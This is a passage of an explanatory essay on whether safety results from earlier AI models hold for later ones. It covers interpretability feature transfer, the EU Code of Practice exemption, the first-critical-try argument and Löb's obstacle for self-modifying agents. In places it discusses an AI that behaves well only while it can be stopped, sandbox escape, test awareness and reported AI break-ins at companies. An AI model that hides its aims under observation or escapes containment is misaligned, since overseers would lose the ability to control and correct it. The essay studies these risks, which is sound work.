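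A safety argument therefore can't rest on the absence of a feature from a single autoencoder. Researchers who find no feature for deception might have found one with another seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests the problem is less severe than it looks. Features that reappear with other seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict text, while the rest have little effect individually. Groups of unstable features also tend to span the same small region of the model's activity, even when the individual features differ. But a feature that has little effect on average because it is rarely active could still matter a great deal when someone triggers a hidden flaw.

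### Larger models and other families

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) tested how well knowledge moves from a small model to a larger one in the same family. They trained a linear map that translates a layer's activity in one model into activity in the other. They then ran the first part of the small model, translated its activity, and ran the rest of the large model on the result. With GPT-2, this combination predicted text about as well as the small model alone. With Gemma 2, it did worse than either model, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2-billion-weight model and 2.36 for the 9-billion-weight model.

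Autoencoders moved from the small model to the large one with such maps worked better than chance but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the large model. Starting further training from a transferred autoencoder saved 30% to 50% of the computation. Part of the shortfall in performance is unavoidable because the larger model's activity varies in more directions than the smaller model's, and a linear map can reach only as many directions as the small model has. A feature that exists only in the larger model may lie mostly outside those directions, so a transferred autoencoder may miss new abilities, which safety testers most need to find.

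Probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activity, transferred better. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on the larger model itself. The researchers also transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between, so a developer who found that a direction worked for one language could infer little about the next.

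In *Atlas-Alignment*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred features between families of models. They started with a labeled dictionary of features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, which they called a Concept Atlas. Then they ran 500,000 passages of text through Gemma and another model, and calculated a map that best aligned the two sets of activity. The best map was restricted to rotations and reflections. It needed no labels for the second model, which was a version of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral or Llama.

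They tested the map on passages they hadn't used to calculate it. For 100 of the atlas's concepts, they checked whether the translated concept picked out the same passages in the new model as in Gemma. The scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.046. In a second test, they used the atlas to search for 454 Llama features, all from one layer, whose meanings they had already confirmed. The right feature almost always came first, and the average score was 0.97 out of 1. They could also steer a model's writing toward a concept. Steering several layers of Llama at once closed 85% of the gap between its ordinary writing and writing that always expressed the concept. The figure was about 24% for both GPT-2 and a small Qwen model.

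This is good evidence that models from different companies represent many of the same concepts. But the experiments didn't test whether a safety property found in one model holds in another. In one example, a search for concepts related to secrets and deception found two relevant features in Llama. A model needs such features to follow a spy novel, so their presence doesn't show that it deceives anyone. The atlas also came from a model with 2 billion weights, and the largest model it described had about 8 billion. The atlas would lack concepts that only a much more capable model has.

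### New architectures

All of these language models are transformers. A model built differently might have no comparable layers or features, and researchers might have to develop new tools for it. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) also warns that monitors of written reasoning would be useless on a model that doesn't reason in language. The essay's main reply to these concerns is that today's models could help researchers adapt their methods.

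Some evidence from image recognition is encouraging. According to Strad, networks with many different architectures learn detectors for edges and curves. But curves are a basic part of almost any picture, and nobody knows whether the features that matter for safety are as universal.

Behavioral tests depend least on architecture, because testers only need to give a system a task and watch what it does. But a correction for test awareness may not work for the next model, as with the two versions of Claude Fable.

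### How AI rules rely on earlier models

The European Union's rules allow companies to rely on earlier models. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. They must assess each of these models before release for risks including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but they need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

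The code makes some of the requirements lighter for a "similarly safe or safer model". A company applies this status to one risk at a time, by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". Three conditions must hold:

1. The company doesn't foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
2. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
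3. There are "no known differences" in such things as architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other good reason to think it has grown.

If these conditions hold, the company doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It still has to assess the model itself and justify its use of the exemption to the EU's AI Office.

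The second condition sensibly excludes clearly more capable models from the exemption, since old results are least reliable for them. But a model with lower scores can still have worse tendencies, and only the third condition covers those. That condition refers to known differences, so a company can meet it more easily if it has looked less hard for them. The exemption also removes the outside evaluation that might find what the company missed. However, companies must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

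A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, unless it was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, people may go on using a model whose exemption no longer has a basis. The conditions contain no explicit rule on whether a model that used the exemption can itself serve as a reference. If it can, small differences could add up from one model to the next, as they do in long chains of medical devices.

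Developers also decide when a new model differs enough to need a full assessment. The code requires them to define trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as amounts of time or computing power. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in an example framework that developers can copy. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

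Such thresholds are practical because developers can measure compute before they know what a model can do. Using them means assuming that nothing dangerous appears between assessments, although Anthropic itself acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### The first system able to cause a catastrophe

Yudkowsky and others argue that tests of earlier models can't establish the safety of the system that matters most. The argument has four premises:

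1. Early AI systems can't cause a catastrophe whatever they do, but eventually one will be able to.
2. Everything people learn from tests before then comes from systems that lack this ability.
3. Having the ability may change how a system behaves, or whether the safeguards around it work.
4. If the first system with the ability causes a catastrophe, people may not get a second try.

Developers would then have to predict correctly, on the first try, how the first such system will behave, based on systems that differ from it in a way that may matter.

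Few people dispute the first premise unless they doubt that AI will ever become so powerful, and the second follows from the meaning of the word "first". Whether the fourth is true depends on the kind of catastrophe. People could recover from many terrible accidents, but not if they had permanently lost control of the system.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. One reason to believe it is that a system whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to behave well while they can stop it, and loses that reason once they can't. Safeguards could also fail even if the system planned nothing of the kind. If a sandbox held only because earlier models weren't skilled enough to get out, years without an escape would not be evidence that it would hold a more skilled model.

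One reply is that AI improves gradually, so the first dangerous system will closely resemble the one before it. Less capable systems should also cause smaller accidents first, as Claude models did when they broke into real companies in 2026. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

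Gradual improvement makes developers more likely to get warnings, but danger can still grow quickly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds at each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the attack in more than a third of attempts. Developers who tracked only completed attacks might see almost no sign of danger until late, so they should also measure success at individual steps.

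Another reply is that research methods improve as models advance. Researchers can give a model what looks like a real opportunity to do harm, as Anthropic does in its sandbox tests, and more capable models can help with the research. But a fake opportunity is informative only if the model believes it is real. Anthropic also hasn't fully established why its newer models do better in these tests. Its results and methods have improved, but it doesn't yet have a theory that predicts what a much more capable model would do.

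The argument is therefore strong against developers who rely on an old model's good record. It is weaker against those who keep improving their methods and test each new model, especially if they come to understand why their safeguards work. The premises don't rule out a theory that explains this, but they mean that its most important prediction will be about a system nobody has tested.

### An agent that must trust its successor

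The same problem has a theoretical version, in which an AI agent builds a more capable successor. The agent can't predict exactly what the successor will do. If it could, it could take those actions itself and wouldn't need a successor, just as someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well. So the agent needs general reasons to trust the successor.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why this is difficult for an agent that relies on proof. Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule using the same system. The agent then knows only that *T* proves each of the successor's actions safe. To approve the successor, it must get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to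 "this action is safe" without knowing which action it will be.

Write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". The agent reasons within *T*, so it needs *T* to prove

□*φ* → *φ*

for every statement *φ* of the form "this action is safe". This looks harmless, since it states only that whatever *T* proves is true. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules it out. If *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* also proves *φ* itself. The proof is short:

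1. Assume that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*.
2. Construct a statement *ψ* that means "if *T* proves *ψ*, then *φ*". Logicians can build such self-referring statements in any system with enough arithmetic.
3. If *T* proves *ψ*, then it proves □*ψ* → *φ*, because that is what *ψ* means. It also proves □*ψ*, because it can check its own proof. From these two it proves *φ*. All of this reasoning can be done inside *T*, so *T* proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
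4. Combining this with step 1, *T* proves □*ψ* → *φ*.
5. But that is *ψ*, so *T* has now proved *ψ*, and it therefore proves □*ψ* as well.
6. From steps 4 and 5, *T* proves *φ*.

An agent that trusted *T* about every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the most harmful one. For *T* to be useful, the agent can trust it only about actions the agent could already prove safe, so it would have to examine the successor's actions one by one.

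The agent can avoid this by using a stronger system than its successor, namely *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. But the successor has only *T*, so it can't approve a successor of its own that uses *T*. To allow ten generations of successors, an agent needs ten such assumptions stacked on top of each other, and each generation has one fewer than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed several ways around this limit but didn't consider the problem solved.

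Later researchers used probabilities instead of certainty. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász presented a system that can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted, and improves them over time. It also learns to rely on its later probabilities. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more now.

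This is much closer to what the agent needed, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow to use. The guarantee also concerns beliefs, so an agent could trust its successor's mathematics and still be wrong about the successor's goals.

Unlike the agent, people can accept the rules of a proof checker such as Lean without a proof in Lean that those rules are sound. They can rely on other grounds, including long experience. They could therefore use the same checker for each new model, as the proposal for guaranteed safe AI requires, but they would still need a precise definition of "safe".
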